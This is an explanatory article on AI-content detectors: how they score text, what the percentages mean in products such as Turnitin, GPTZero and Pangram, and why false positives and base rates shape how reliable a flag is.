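# When AI-Content Detectors Add Confusion: False Alarms, Misread Scores and How to Report Results

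## What does a detector's score measure?

An AI-content detector reports whether a text, image, video or sound recording came from an AI system or a person. Teachers run student essays through detectors, magazines check submitted stories, and journalists test pictures that spread after an attack or a disaster. Detectors use quite different techniques, and the best now make very few mistakes in tests. Most give a numerical score. People can misread this score even when the detector works well, because a percentage can measure different things in different products.

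Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor who pastes a fluent, orderly biology essay into a detector and gets back "98% AI-generated". That figure could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the share of sentences that look AI-written, the probability that the student used AI at some stage, or a statistical model's raw output rescaled to look like a percentage. These quantities can differ widely for the same essay. If a student writes nine pages and pastes in a tenth page from a chatbot, the probability that AI contributed is 100%, the AI share is 10%, and the probability that AI wrote the whole essay is zero.

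### How detectors work

Most text detectors are classifiers. Their makers collect human and AI texts, label each one, and adjust a statistical model until its output separates the two groups as well as possible. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026), a study from the testing organisation ETS, describes two designs. Some makers choose measurable features of style and feed them to a simple model, so that people can later inspect which features drove a result. Others retrain a whole language model on the labelled texts. This is usually slightly more accurate, but it hides the reasons for a result, and performance can drop sharply on new genres or unfamiliar AI models. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, uses the second design. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) described it as a neural network they trained to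 tell human and AI texts apart.

Other detectors use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If that mean is 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Chatbots build sentences out of likely words, so their prose tends to score low. GPTZero, another widely used detector, combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the text's predictability varies from one part to another, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tested several products.

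Low perplexity is a real sign of AI writing, but human writing can have it too. Someone writing in a second language may stick to common words, and technical fields encourage stock phrases. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. The essays' perplexity rose, and the detectors of the time flagged far fewer of them, even though they now contained AI's work.

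Hao's own experiment shows how much a detector's score depends on its training examples. He generated 400 essays with each of several OpenAI models, on two topics from the GRE admissions test, and trained a separate detector for each model on features of perplexity. The detectors for GPT-4 and closely related models worked well on essays from any model in that group, but most of them did poorly on essays by GPT-5. A detector trained on essays from all the models handled essays from every one of them.

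A watermark reader looks for a signal that the generator put in the text. While writing, the AI system slightly favours a chosen subset of words, and the matching reader checks whether those words appear more often than chance would explain. A hit is good evidence that the text came from that generator. Finding no watermark proves little, since many generators don't add one, and Hao notes that even modest paraphrasing can weaken or erase one.

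For pictures, video and sound, some detectors are again classifiers. Others are forensic filters, which process a file so that traces of tampering show up. The *Columbia Journalism Review* guide *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) lists the traces that such tools look for: inconsistent colours, unexpected noise, and movements that break the laws of physics. Error level analysis brightens the parts of a photograph that change differently from the rest when the software saves it again. This produces a second picture, which a person has to interpret.

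Without changing a file's content, provenance metadata attaches a signed record of how the file was made and who edited it. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed. Schnell cautions that it does not show the record was true or complete when signed.

Finally, a person can simply show a chatbot the text and ask. This used to be a bad idea. In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) warned against asking a language model whether it wrote something, because such models make up answers, and Hao still called the method "highly unreliable". The newest models are much more accurate. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models the same prompt and one document at a time, without web access. On a sample of 860 documents,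 GPT-4o from 2024 classified the prose correctly 55% of the time, little better than chance. GPT-5.2 from 2025 reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Of 9,687 English documents by human authors, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one as AI-written and Pangram 4.1 flagged none. One of the co-authors works for Pangram, though the comparison hardly favors the company, since it puts general-purpose chatbots level with its product.

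Chatbots can go wrong in their own way, by relying on misleading clues. When Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the writing must predate language models, its accuracy on AI prose built from human ideas fell from 80% to 35%.

### What the percentage means in five products

The percentage Turnitin shows instructors is the share of sentences it labels as AI. Since an update in October 2026, its English model has scored each sentence from 0 to 1, taking the surrounding text into account. It labels a sentence AI if the score exceeds a set value. Lists, headings, references and tables do not count, so "98%" may cover much less than 98% of the file. Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of any figure from 1% to 19% because, according to its *Using the AI Writing Report*, it found more false positives in that range.

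GPTZero sorts the whole document into one of three classes, AI, Mixed or Human, and reports the model's confidence in that class as a percentage. "100% AI" therefore does not mean that AI wrote 100% of the sentences. The company also labels each result "highly confident" for an error rate below 2%, "moderately confident" for around 10%, or "uncertain" for 14% or more. According to GPTZero's *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?*, 90% means the detector is right 90% of the time on similar documents. This is a claim that the detector is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, but the claim covers only similar documents. As Schnell points out, a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may not be calibrated for a classroom where AI essays are much rarer or much more common.

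Pangram's score is also a share of the text. The company explains in *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) that 30% on a ten-page paper means roughly three pages have patterns typical of a language model, and that the share includes writing that AI only assisted. Pangram 4, released in July 2026, shows separate percentages for AI-generated, AI-assisted and human text.

Besides those shares, Pangram gives each segment of text a score and a confidence level, both of which are easy to misread. Utomo (2026), who works for a company that runs the detector on its own drafts, quotes the technical documentation on both in *Pangram 4*. The score is the probability that the segment is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. If those probabilities are 40% and 50%, the score is 0.65, although the model gives only a 40% chance that the segment is AI-generated. The confidence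 level is High, Medium or Low, and reflects how strongly the model's internal probabilities favour one answer. Pangram does not present it as a calibrated probability of being right.

The same paragraph can also get a different label when a user submits it with different text around it, because the model processes a document in overlapping stretches of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words).

Copyleaks' *AI Text Detector Response* defines the company's AI score as the share of the text's words that its model classifies as AI-generated. Grammarly's *AI Detection API (Beta)* lists both a confidence that the document is AI-generated and an AI-generated percentage.

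Suppose a student pastes three chatbot pages into a ten-page essay and every detector works perfectly. Turnitin, Pangram and Copyleaks should all show something near 30%, while GPTZero should show a high percentage next to the word "Mixed". A share reported by a detector is still an estimate. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram 4.1's percentages are outputs of the detector, and that nobody has independently established how much of the text AI wrote.

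Scores from image tools are also hard to interpret. The CJR guide gives the example of a reporter whose tool rates a photograph "70 percent human" and "30 percent artificial". The reporter still does not know which parts of the picture were altered, or whether the change was a colour correction or an invented explosion.

### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

A detector flags an item as AI-made when the item's score is at or above a set threshold. Sensitivity is the share of AI-made items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags. The table shows the results of testing an invented detector, with scores from 0 to 100, on 100 human texts and 100 AI texts.

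| Threshold | Human texts flagged | AI texts flagged | AI texts missed | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 96 | 4 | 184 |
| 80 | 4 | 88 | 12 | 184 |
| 95 | 1 | 70 | 30 | 169 |

Because there are 100 texts of each kind, the counts are also percentages. At a threshold of 80, the false-positive rate is 4% and the sensitivity is 88%. The texts and their scores are the same in every row, and only the threshold changes. Raising it flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI text. Accuracy alone doesn't show this trade-off. The detector is right 92% of the time at both 50 and 80, but at 50 it flags three times as many human-written texts. Neither the false-positive rate nor the sensitivity gives the probability that a flagged text is AI-made, which also depends on how common AI text is among the texts checked.

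Companies that sell to schools generally choose a high threshold. Turnitin aims to flag fewer than 1 in 100 fully human documents and accepts that it will miss some AI text as a result. In its own example, a document marked as 50% AI could contain as much as 65%. GPTZero leans towards "human" in uncertain cases.

Verdicts given in words also depend on thresholds. Pangram 4 calls a document "AI" only if at least 80% of its characters are labeled AI-generated, and "Human" only if at least 90% are labeled human, so an essay that is three-quarters AI is rated "Mixed". The published error rate can change depending on whether a tester counts "Mixed" as a detection. Epoch AI counted it as a miss and found that an earlier version, Pangram 3.3.2, missed 10.1% of AI passages written to imitate particular authors. Counting it as a detection would have lowered the figure to 6.1%.

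### The error that no detector can remove

Better engineering lowers both error rates, and Schnell asks how low they can go. He supposes that every essay is drawn at random from one of two sources, human or AI. The human source produces a given text x with probability H(x), and the AI source with probability A(x). If the detector has the exact probabilities for both sources, and the sources are equally likely beforehand, the best possible rule is to pick whichever source makes the text more probable. That rule fails when the text came from the other source, and the chance of drawing x and misclassifying it is half the smaller of H(x) and A(x). Adding these chances over all possible texts gives the smallest average error that any detector can achieve.

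Statisticians write the result with the total variation distance, TV, which runs from 0 for two identical distributions to 1 for two that share no text at all:

TV = ½ × the sum over all texts of |H(x) − A(x)|

smallest average error = ½(1 − TV)

Suppose only three essays could exist. People write them with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and AI writes them with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. The differences are 60, 0 and 60 points, so TV is half their sum, 0.6, and the smallest average error is 20%. No detector that sees only the essay can do better, because the text doesn't contain enough information to determine who wrote it. The error could reach zero only if AI could never produce any text that a person might write.

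The formula gives no value for TV, which has to be measured, so it does not prove that detection fails. In the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used, Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged about 0.01% of human-written English texts. Their average error was about 1.5%, which implies a TV of roughly 0.97 or more for that material. Similarly, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period that the researchers treated as human writing.

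The formula also sets a minimum for the average of the two error rates, not for each one. A company can push false positives very close to zero if it accepts nearly all the unavoidable error, plus some extra, as missed AI text.

TV has no fixed value, which weakens any single figure. Schnell argues that a novelist, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce text with different distributions, as do different AI models under different prompts. Epoch AI's test shows how much the prompt alone can change the result. The researchers collected 495 passages that 99 authors had published before 2022. They then had three AI models write 297 passages from plain prompts, and another 297 after reading five samples of an author's work and being told to imitate the style. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. No detector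 missed more than 2 of the 297 AI passages written from plain prompts. Of the imitations, Pangram missed 30, GPTZero 32 and Originality.ai 53, and all three missed about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing.

Extra text never makes the ideal detector worse and usually helps, which is one reason Turnitin requires at least 300 words of prose.

### Three claims in one number

A score of "98% AI-generated" bears directly on whether an essay resembles AI writing. The instructor may also take it to mean that AI produced the essay and that the student broke a rule. Concluding that AI produced it takes further evidence and a decision about what counts as AI-written. Researchers and companies define that differently. Some of the benchmarks in the study by Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even though in the lightest cases the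 model had changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies an AI label only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. The same document can therefore be correctly labeled AI-written under one definition and human under the other.

Whether a student committed misconduct depends on the course rules and what the student did. A student who uses a permitted grammar tool may be flagged, while one who breaks the rules by rewording a chatbot's argument may not be, because a person wrote the prose. Turnitin states that it does not determine misconduct, and GPTZero advises against punishing anyone based on a detection result alone.

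Schnell suggests that an instructor who needs to settle the matter should collect new evidence instead of seeking a more confident reading of the same text. The instructor can ask why the student chose a particular example, change an assumption and see whether the argument still holds, or look at drafts and notes. Such a conversation is also fallible, because a student may do badly out of nerves or poor spoken English, but it concerns the student's own understanding, which cannot be determined by analyzing the finished prose.

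## Why can an accurate detector be wrong about most of what it flags?

An instructor looking at a flag needs to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged items that are AI-made. It depends on the base rate, the share of AI-made items among everything people run through the detector.

Schnell works through an example with 10,000 essays and a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. If AI wrote 1% of the essays, the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are right, even though it classified 95% of all the essays correctly. If AI wrote half of the essays, the same detector flags 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, and 95% of its flags are right.

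Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

### Odds before and after a flag

The rule is easier to use with odds. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 that a given essay is AI-made. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate:

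odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Schnell's detector has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 5 = 19, so a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-generated by 19. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, a probability of 19 in 118, or 16%. Even odds become 19 to 1, or 95%.

The odds form also helps with interpreting a score such as "98% AI-generated". Suppose the score is a probability, and the company calibrated it on equal numbers of human and AI texts. Then 98% means odds of 49 to 1, and because the odds started out even, the evidence in the text multiplied them by 49. In a class where AI wrote 1% of the essays, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the same evidence raises them to 49 to 99, a probability of 33%.

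The table compares Schnell's detector with two better ones. The last column uses roughly the error rates that Desai and colleagues measured for the best detectors in their benchmarks.

| Base rate | Sensitivity 95%, false positives 5% | Sensitivity 90%, false positives 1% | Sensitivity 97%, false positives 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 91% |
| 1% | 16% | 48% | 99% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99.9% |
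| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.99% |

The middle detector catches fewer AI texts than Schnell's, but its flags are more likely to be correct in every row because its likelihood ratio is higher, at 90. Raising its sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase that ratio only to 100, while halving its false-positive rate would double it.

Very low false-positive rates are hard to measure, though. A detector that wrongly flags 0.03% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 9,687 human documents in the English test by Desai and colleagues. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.01% to 0.03% hardly matters at a base rate of 1%, but at a base rate of 0.1% it lowers the positive predictive value from 91% to 76%.

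Clean results become less reliable as the base rate rises. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the matching formula for the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged items that are negative. If AI wrote half of 10,000 essays, the middle detector misses 500 of them and correctly passes 4,950 human ones, so 9% of the essays it passes are AI-made. At a base rate of 1%, that share falls to 0.1%.

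### How false alarms add up

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays and its errors are independent of each other, a student who hands in 40 essays of her own has about a 33% chance of at least one false flag. The chance that all 40 pass is 0.99^40, or about 67%.

A detector's errors may not be independent, so false flags can pile up on the same people. If 1,000 honest students each write 40 essays, a detector with a 1% error rate makes about 400 false flags. If these fall at random, about 330 students get at least one, and most of those get exactly one. But if the detector misreads the style of only 20 students and flags half of their essays, the error rate is still 1%, and each of those students has about 20 flags. An instructor who counts the 20 flags as separate pieces of evidence will be almost certain that the student cheated, even though all of them have the same cause.

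In real data, a detector's error rate is higher per person than per essay. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran detectors on applications to an American master's program, most of which had five essays. They assumed that applicants in 2020, 2021 and 2022 had not used AI, because the 2022 deadline was one day after ChatGPT's release.

| Setting | Human essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
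|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence only | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "Mixed" at any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" only | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

If each of an applicant's five essays had an independent 1.0% to 1.6% chance of a false flag, 4.9% to 7.7% of applicants would have at least one, slightly more than the detector actually flagged. So the errors fell almost at random, with a little clustering on particular people. However, five essays on set topics are a weak test of clustering over a whole degree. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that one detector's false flags also clustered by website, and suggests site templates as a possible cause.

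Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* describes how Vanderbilt University put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year. Turnitin's reported false-positive rate of 1% implied about 750 false flags, and the university switched the detector off. That figure assumes that students wrote every paper themselves, and it doesn't tell us what share of all the flags were wrong. If AI had written a tenth of the papers and the detector had caught 90% of those, it would have flagged 6,750 papers correctly and 675 wrongly. Most flags would have been right, but hundreds of students would still have had to defend their own work.

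### What a second detector adds

When two detectors make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply. If each has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, an essay flagged by both has a combined ratio of 90 × 90 = 8,100. If 1% of essays are AI-written, 99% of those flagged by both detectors are AI-written, compared with 48% of those flagged with one detector alone. Requiring both flags also catches fewer AI essays, 81% instead of 90%.

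Independence here means that, among human texts, a flag from one detector makes a flag from the other no more likely, and likewise among AI texts. The web-content study tested this on 1.77 million English-language pages from before 2022, which it treated as human writing. It used an open version of Pangram's model and Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. The detectors had 5,278 flagged pages in common, compared with the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

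The open Pangram model alone wrongly flagged roughly 180,000 of those pages. Requiring Binoculars to agree would remove nearly all the false flags, but also nearly all the correct ones. A second detector needs to be independent of the first, and it also needs to flag AI text more often than human text. The researchers estimated that on real web pages Binoculars flags AI text hardly more often than human text, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It did much better on a standard benchmark, where it caught 73% of fully AI-written texts.

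The two detectors also tended to miss the same AI texts, and the overlap was larger between two models from the same company. On that benchmark, the commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the open Pangram model missed, but only 4% of those the open model caught. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their estimate because including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

Older detectors shared false positives as well. In the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all seven to wrongly flag at most about 3 of the same essays, but they flagged 18. Seven matching flags were therefore not overwhelming proof that AI wrote an essay.

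Running several detectors and quoting only the one that flags makes false alarms more likely. In Liang's test of seven detectors, 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one. Even with five good, independent detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, a human text has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. The likelihood ratio of "one of my five detectors flagged it" is therefore about 20, down from 90 for a single detector chosen in advance. If each detector catches 90% of AI texts and all five err independently, one flag and four clean results favor human authorship by more than 100 to 1. That figure would be lower if the detectors tended to miss the same AI texts, but leaving out the clean results can still make evidence of human authorship look like evidence of AI use.

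### Which base rate?

Few people who read a detector's result know the base rate, which depends on why the text was checked. A university that screens every submission should start from the share of AI essays among all submissions. An instructor who checks one essay because it cites a book that doesn't exist starts from a higher figure. If the invented book already makes AI authorship as likely as not, a flag from the middle detector in the first table raises the probability to 99%. If the university screens every submission and 1% are AI essays, the same flag raises the probability to 48%.

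A vague suspicion is much weaker evidence of AI use than a citation to an invented book. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge a set of essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI. When the officers leaned towards AI, GPTZero agreed 68% of the time, so their hunches roughly doubled the odds that it had classified an essay as AI. A hunch that accurate raises a 10% probability of AI use to about 19%. The hunch and the flag may not be separate evidence either. If smooth, formulaic prose made the reader suspicious, the detector may be reacting to the same prose.

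The base rate also depends on what counts as AI-made. The *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026), from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, found that 94% of students use generative AI to help with assessed work, while 12% put AI-generated text directly into it, up from 3% in 2024. According to The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*, 25% generate text and edit it before submitting. The most common use is asking for an explanation of a concept. Someone who uses 94% as the base rate will believe almost any flag, although most of those students may have written every sentence themselves.

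American surveys show a similar spread. The University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* reports that 63% of respondents used AI somewhere in their writing. Of those, 80% used it to proofread and 14% to produce an entire text, which is about 9% of all respondents. According to Slashdot's *85% of College Students Report AI Use*, 19% of students in a 2025 survey by the news site Inside Higher Ed had used AI to write full essays.

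These surveys count students, but a detector checks essays. A student who pasted in AI text once and wrote nine other essays unaided still counts towards the 12%, so the share of essays containing AI text could be far lower. It could also be higher, because students may not admit everything. Teachers' impressions are no substitute for this data. In a College Board survey of more than 3,000 faculty members, almost half believed that at least half of their students used AI for writing tasks, but that category includes much lighter help than generating an essay.

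### Are most flags now right?

These figures support a serious objection to the base-rate argument, which is that its assumption that 1% of a class's essays are AI-written is out of date. If 12% are AI-written, the middle detector is right about 92% of the time when it flags an essay, and Schnell's weaker one about 72%.

The admissions data strengthen the reply without requiring a guess about the base rate. In 2025, GPTZero's strictest setting flagged 29.4% of essays and at least one essay from 56.1% of applicants. The same setting had wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the earlier essays. If that error rate still held, at most about 1 in 100 of the 2025 flags was false. Any institution can calculate this limit by dividing its detector's false-positive rate by the share of texts flagged. If a college has a 1% false-positive rate and 2% of its essays are flagged, up to half of those flags could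 be false. If 30% are flagged, at most 1 in 30 flags is false.

So the reply is correct in some settings, but it depends on a false-positive rate that holds for the texts being checked. In the web-content study, the rate did not hold. The researchers set the open Pangram model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human texts in a benchmark. At that threshold, the model flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages from the same period that mixed English with another language. The study estimates that by August 2026, 20% of such bilingual pages contained AI text. If the detector catches 72% of AI pages, as it did on the benchmark, only about 39% of its flags on bilingual pages would be right. On English-only pages, where the estimated base rate is 33%, about 89% would be right. The commercial Pangram 4 was far more accurate on a sample of the same early pages,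 so these results show the risk of relying on unchecked error rates, not how well the best detectors perform.

### Estimating how much AI text there is

A detector that is wrong about many individual texts can still help to measure a large collection. Its flags come from two sources, AI texts it catches and human texts it mistakes:

share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

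Solving for the base rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose the middle detector flags 189 of 10,000 essays, or 1.89%. The estimated share of AI-written essays is (1.89 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) = 1%, which is right even though fewer than half of the 189 flags are correct. We can estimate how many essays AI wrote this way, but not identify which ones.

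*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African study, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9% (the share of uninfected people who correctly test negative), the corrected figure is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because the specificity came from only 32 uninfected people. A corrected figure for a text detector is similarly uncertain when the false-positive rate comes from a handful of human essays. The formula can't be used when the detector flags human and AI texts equally often, because the denominator is then zero. If the flagged share is below the assumed false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative answer, a sign that the assumed rate is wrong for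 that collection.

Using the wrong error rate can also make human text count as AI text. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) studied computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv with a method that estimates the AI share of a group of papers from their adjectives. For papers from 2020 to 2022, the method estimated an AI share of 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers. The researchers treated almost all of that as error, so they corrected each group with its own rate. Their corrected estimates for 2023 to 2025 were 21.4% for reviews and 14.0% for the rest.

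The web-content study does this for 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates false-positive rates from the 30 snapshots made before 2022 and lets them vary with a page's language, length, type of domain and position in the web's network of links. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because nobody knows which recent pages AI wrote, so the study uses labeled benchmark texts. It excludes texts that overlapped with a detector's training data, which lowered the open Pangram model's measured sensitivity on fully AI-written English from 90% to 73%. Including those texts would have led the study to underestimate the amount of AI text by about a fifth. The study also allows both error rates to change after generative AI became common.

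The study estimates that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate covers only pages that a web crawler can reach and that have at least 500 characters of text, which leaves out most social media posts. It is less certain for non-English pages, where the detector caught only 36% of benchmark AI texts.

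Someone checking a web page can use these estimates as starting odds. AI text appears on about 29.5% of .com pages and 5.8% of .gov pages. If the middle detector kept its error rates on both, about 97% of its flags would be correct on .com pages and 85% on .gov pages.

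## How often do essay checkers flag human writing?

Published false-positive rates for text detectors range from 0% to 100%. Leading commercial detectors now usually have rates below 1% on passages of a few hundred words. The very high rates come from older or free detectors, often with a poorly chosen threshold. Even good detectors are more likely to falsely flag some kinds of text and text prepared in certain ways.

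### The detectors of 2023

OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023. In the company's tests, it caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, so a flag multiplied the odds that a text was AI-made by only about 2.9. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy.

A study by Liang and colleagues from the same year did more to shape opinion. On average, seven detectors flagged 61.3% of its 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, as AI-written. They were far more accurate on essays by American schoolchildren. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to 11.6%.

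Most of those detectors relied on perplexity, which can disadvantage second-language writers. Suppose, for illustration, that essays by native speakers have an average perplexity of 60 and essays by second-language writers average 38, with both groups following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A company tests its detector only on native speakers, flags everything below 40, and finds a false-positive rate of about 2%. The same rule flags 58% of the second-language essays. Lowering the threshold to 18 would cut that to about 2%, but if AI essays average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the detector would then catch only about a third of them.

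Jiang, Hao and colleagues, by contrast, found no bias against non-native speakers in the detectors they built for *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment* (2024). They used a large sample of GRE essays and combined perplexity with measures from the testing organisation's essay-scoring software. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate. Hao cites this result against calls to ban detectors and notes that Liang's dataset was small.

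Both results can be right because they concern different detectors. Liang's team tested products that were publicly available in early 2023 on a group whose writing may have been scarce in the human examples used to train them. Jiang's team trained detectors on essays from the same exam they used for testing. They showed that a detector can treat second-language writers fairly if its makers collect the right examples. This doesn't guarantee that a commercial product will be fair, since outsiders don't know what the company trained it on. Liang's comparison also has a weakness, because the TOEFL candidates and the American pupils differed in age, topic and type of essay as well as in their command of English.

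In other tests from that period, detectors tended to miss AI text instead. Weber-Wulff and colleagues concluded that the 14 tools they tested leaned towards calling text human. They also describe van Oijen's test of seven tools, none of which flagged any of five human texts. The tools' overall accuracy on AI texts was only 28%.

### Error rates of current commercial detectors

Outside researchers have measured much lower rates for newer products. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 pre-2020 human passages from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. They had four AI models write passages of matching length on the same topics, then ran all the passages through three commercial detectors.

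The table compares their results at a threshold of 0.5 with those of Isley and colleagues and of Epoch AI, which tested the versions available in June 2026. For the admissions essays, it counts only verdicts of "AI", and only high-confidence ones from GPTZero.

| Human texts | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,992 passages in six genres, from before 2020 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
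| 495 passages by 99 published authors, from before 2022 | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Admissions essays submitted in 2020–2022 | 0.1–0.3% | not tested | 0.0–0.1% |

If a checker flags none of 1,992 human-written passages, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. If it flags none of 495, the rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The second limit should be somewhat higher, because Epoch AI took five passages from each author, and passages by the same person tend to be similar.

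Originality.ai's false-alarm rate varied with the choice of texts. In Epoch AI's test, it wrongly flagged 19 passages as AI-written. Of these, 16 were fiction, about a tenth of all the fiction passages. But it flagged almost none of the 1,000 novel excerpts in Jabarian and Imas's corpus. Those came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of old books that anyone can download. Detector makers may well have trained on such books, which would make them unusually easy to recognise as human.

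None of these tests included Turnitin. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a study by Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic who also founded an AI company. Atamhenwan put 81 essays through Turnitin, some written by humans, some by chatbots and some mixed. It flagged none of the fully human essays. That is consistent with Turnitin's aim of keeping false positives under 1%, but the sample is far too small to confirm it. Even if all 81 essays had been human and none were flagged, the true false positive rate could be as high as 3.6%. Do mentions a study in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments, but the true rate there could still be almost 2%.

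### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

A detector can have a low false-positive rate simply because it rarely flags anything. Jabarian and Imas account for this by setting a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate an institution will tolerate. They adjust each detector's threshold until the detector meets the cap on the human passages, then count the AI passages it misses. The table gives the range across the four AI models.

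| Cap on false positives | AI texts missed by GPTZero | By Originality.ai | By Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | 7–51% | 1–2% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 1–23% | 0.1–0.4% |
| 1% | 0.2–3% | 0.4–14% | 0.05–0.3% |

Pangram did best at every cap, and the researchers call it the only detector that meets a strict cap without losing accuracy. GPTZero got its 100% because a cap of 0.5% allows nine false alarms, and it flagged about 14 human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. It gave those passages scores about as high as those of the AI passages, so the only way to get below 14 was to set the threshold so high that it flagged nothing at all. With only 14 errors, GPTZero's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere between about 0.4% and 1.2%, so another sample might have put it under the cap.

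The corpus was too small to show whether a detector meets the strictest cap, which allows one false flag in 10,000 texts. It had fewer than 2,000 human passages, so a single false flag gives a rate of about 0.05%, five times the cap. Pangram and Originality.ai both exceeded the cap this way.

The corpus contains no essays, which is its main limit for someone who checks them. Its human texts are news, novels and reviews, and its AI texts came from one simple prompt asking for a passage on a given topic. Of these tests, the one on admissions essays is the closest match to student work.

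### Why some detectors flag almost everything

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native English writers had sent to Wordvice, a company that sells professional editing and employs one of the researchers. About 105,000 of the manuscripts dated from 2018 to 2022, and the researchers treated all of these as human. Four detectors that measure text predictability each flagged at least 99.6% of these manuscripts as AI-written. Binoculars flagged at most 0.1%, and three other detectors flagged about 2% or less. The remaining five flagged between 17% and 93%.

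Much of that spread comes from the threshold. The detectors produce different kinds of scores, so the researchers converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for any detector. One of the four detectors measures entropy, a language model's average uncertainty about the next word, and the conversion counted any text with an entropy below 4 as AI. The manuscripts' average score corresponds to an entropy of about 2.7, so nearly all of them were flagged as AI.

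A detector that flags every human text has the wrong threshold for that kind of text, and its flags are not evidence of AI writing. With a better threshold, it might separate human from AI writing quite well, or not at all. The study can't show which, because it included no AI texts. For the same reason, a low flag rate in the study doesn't prove that a detector is good. Binoculars rarely flagged these manuscripts, but it rarely flagged AI text on web pages either.

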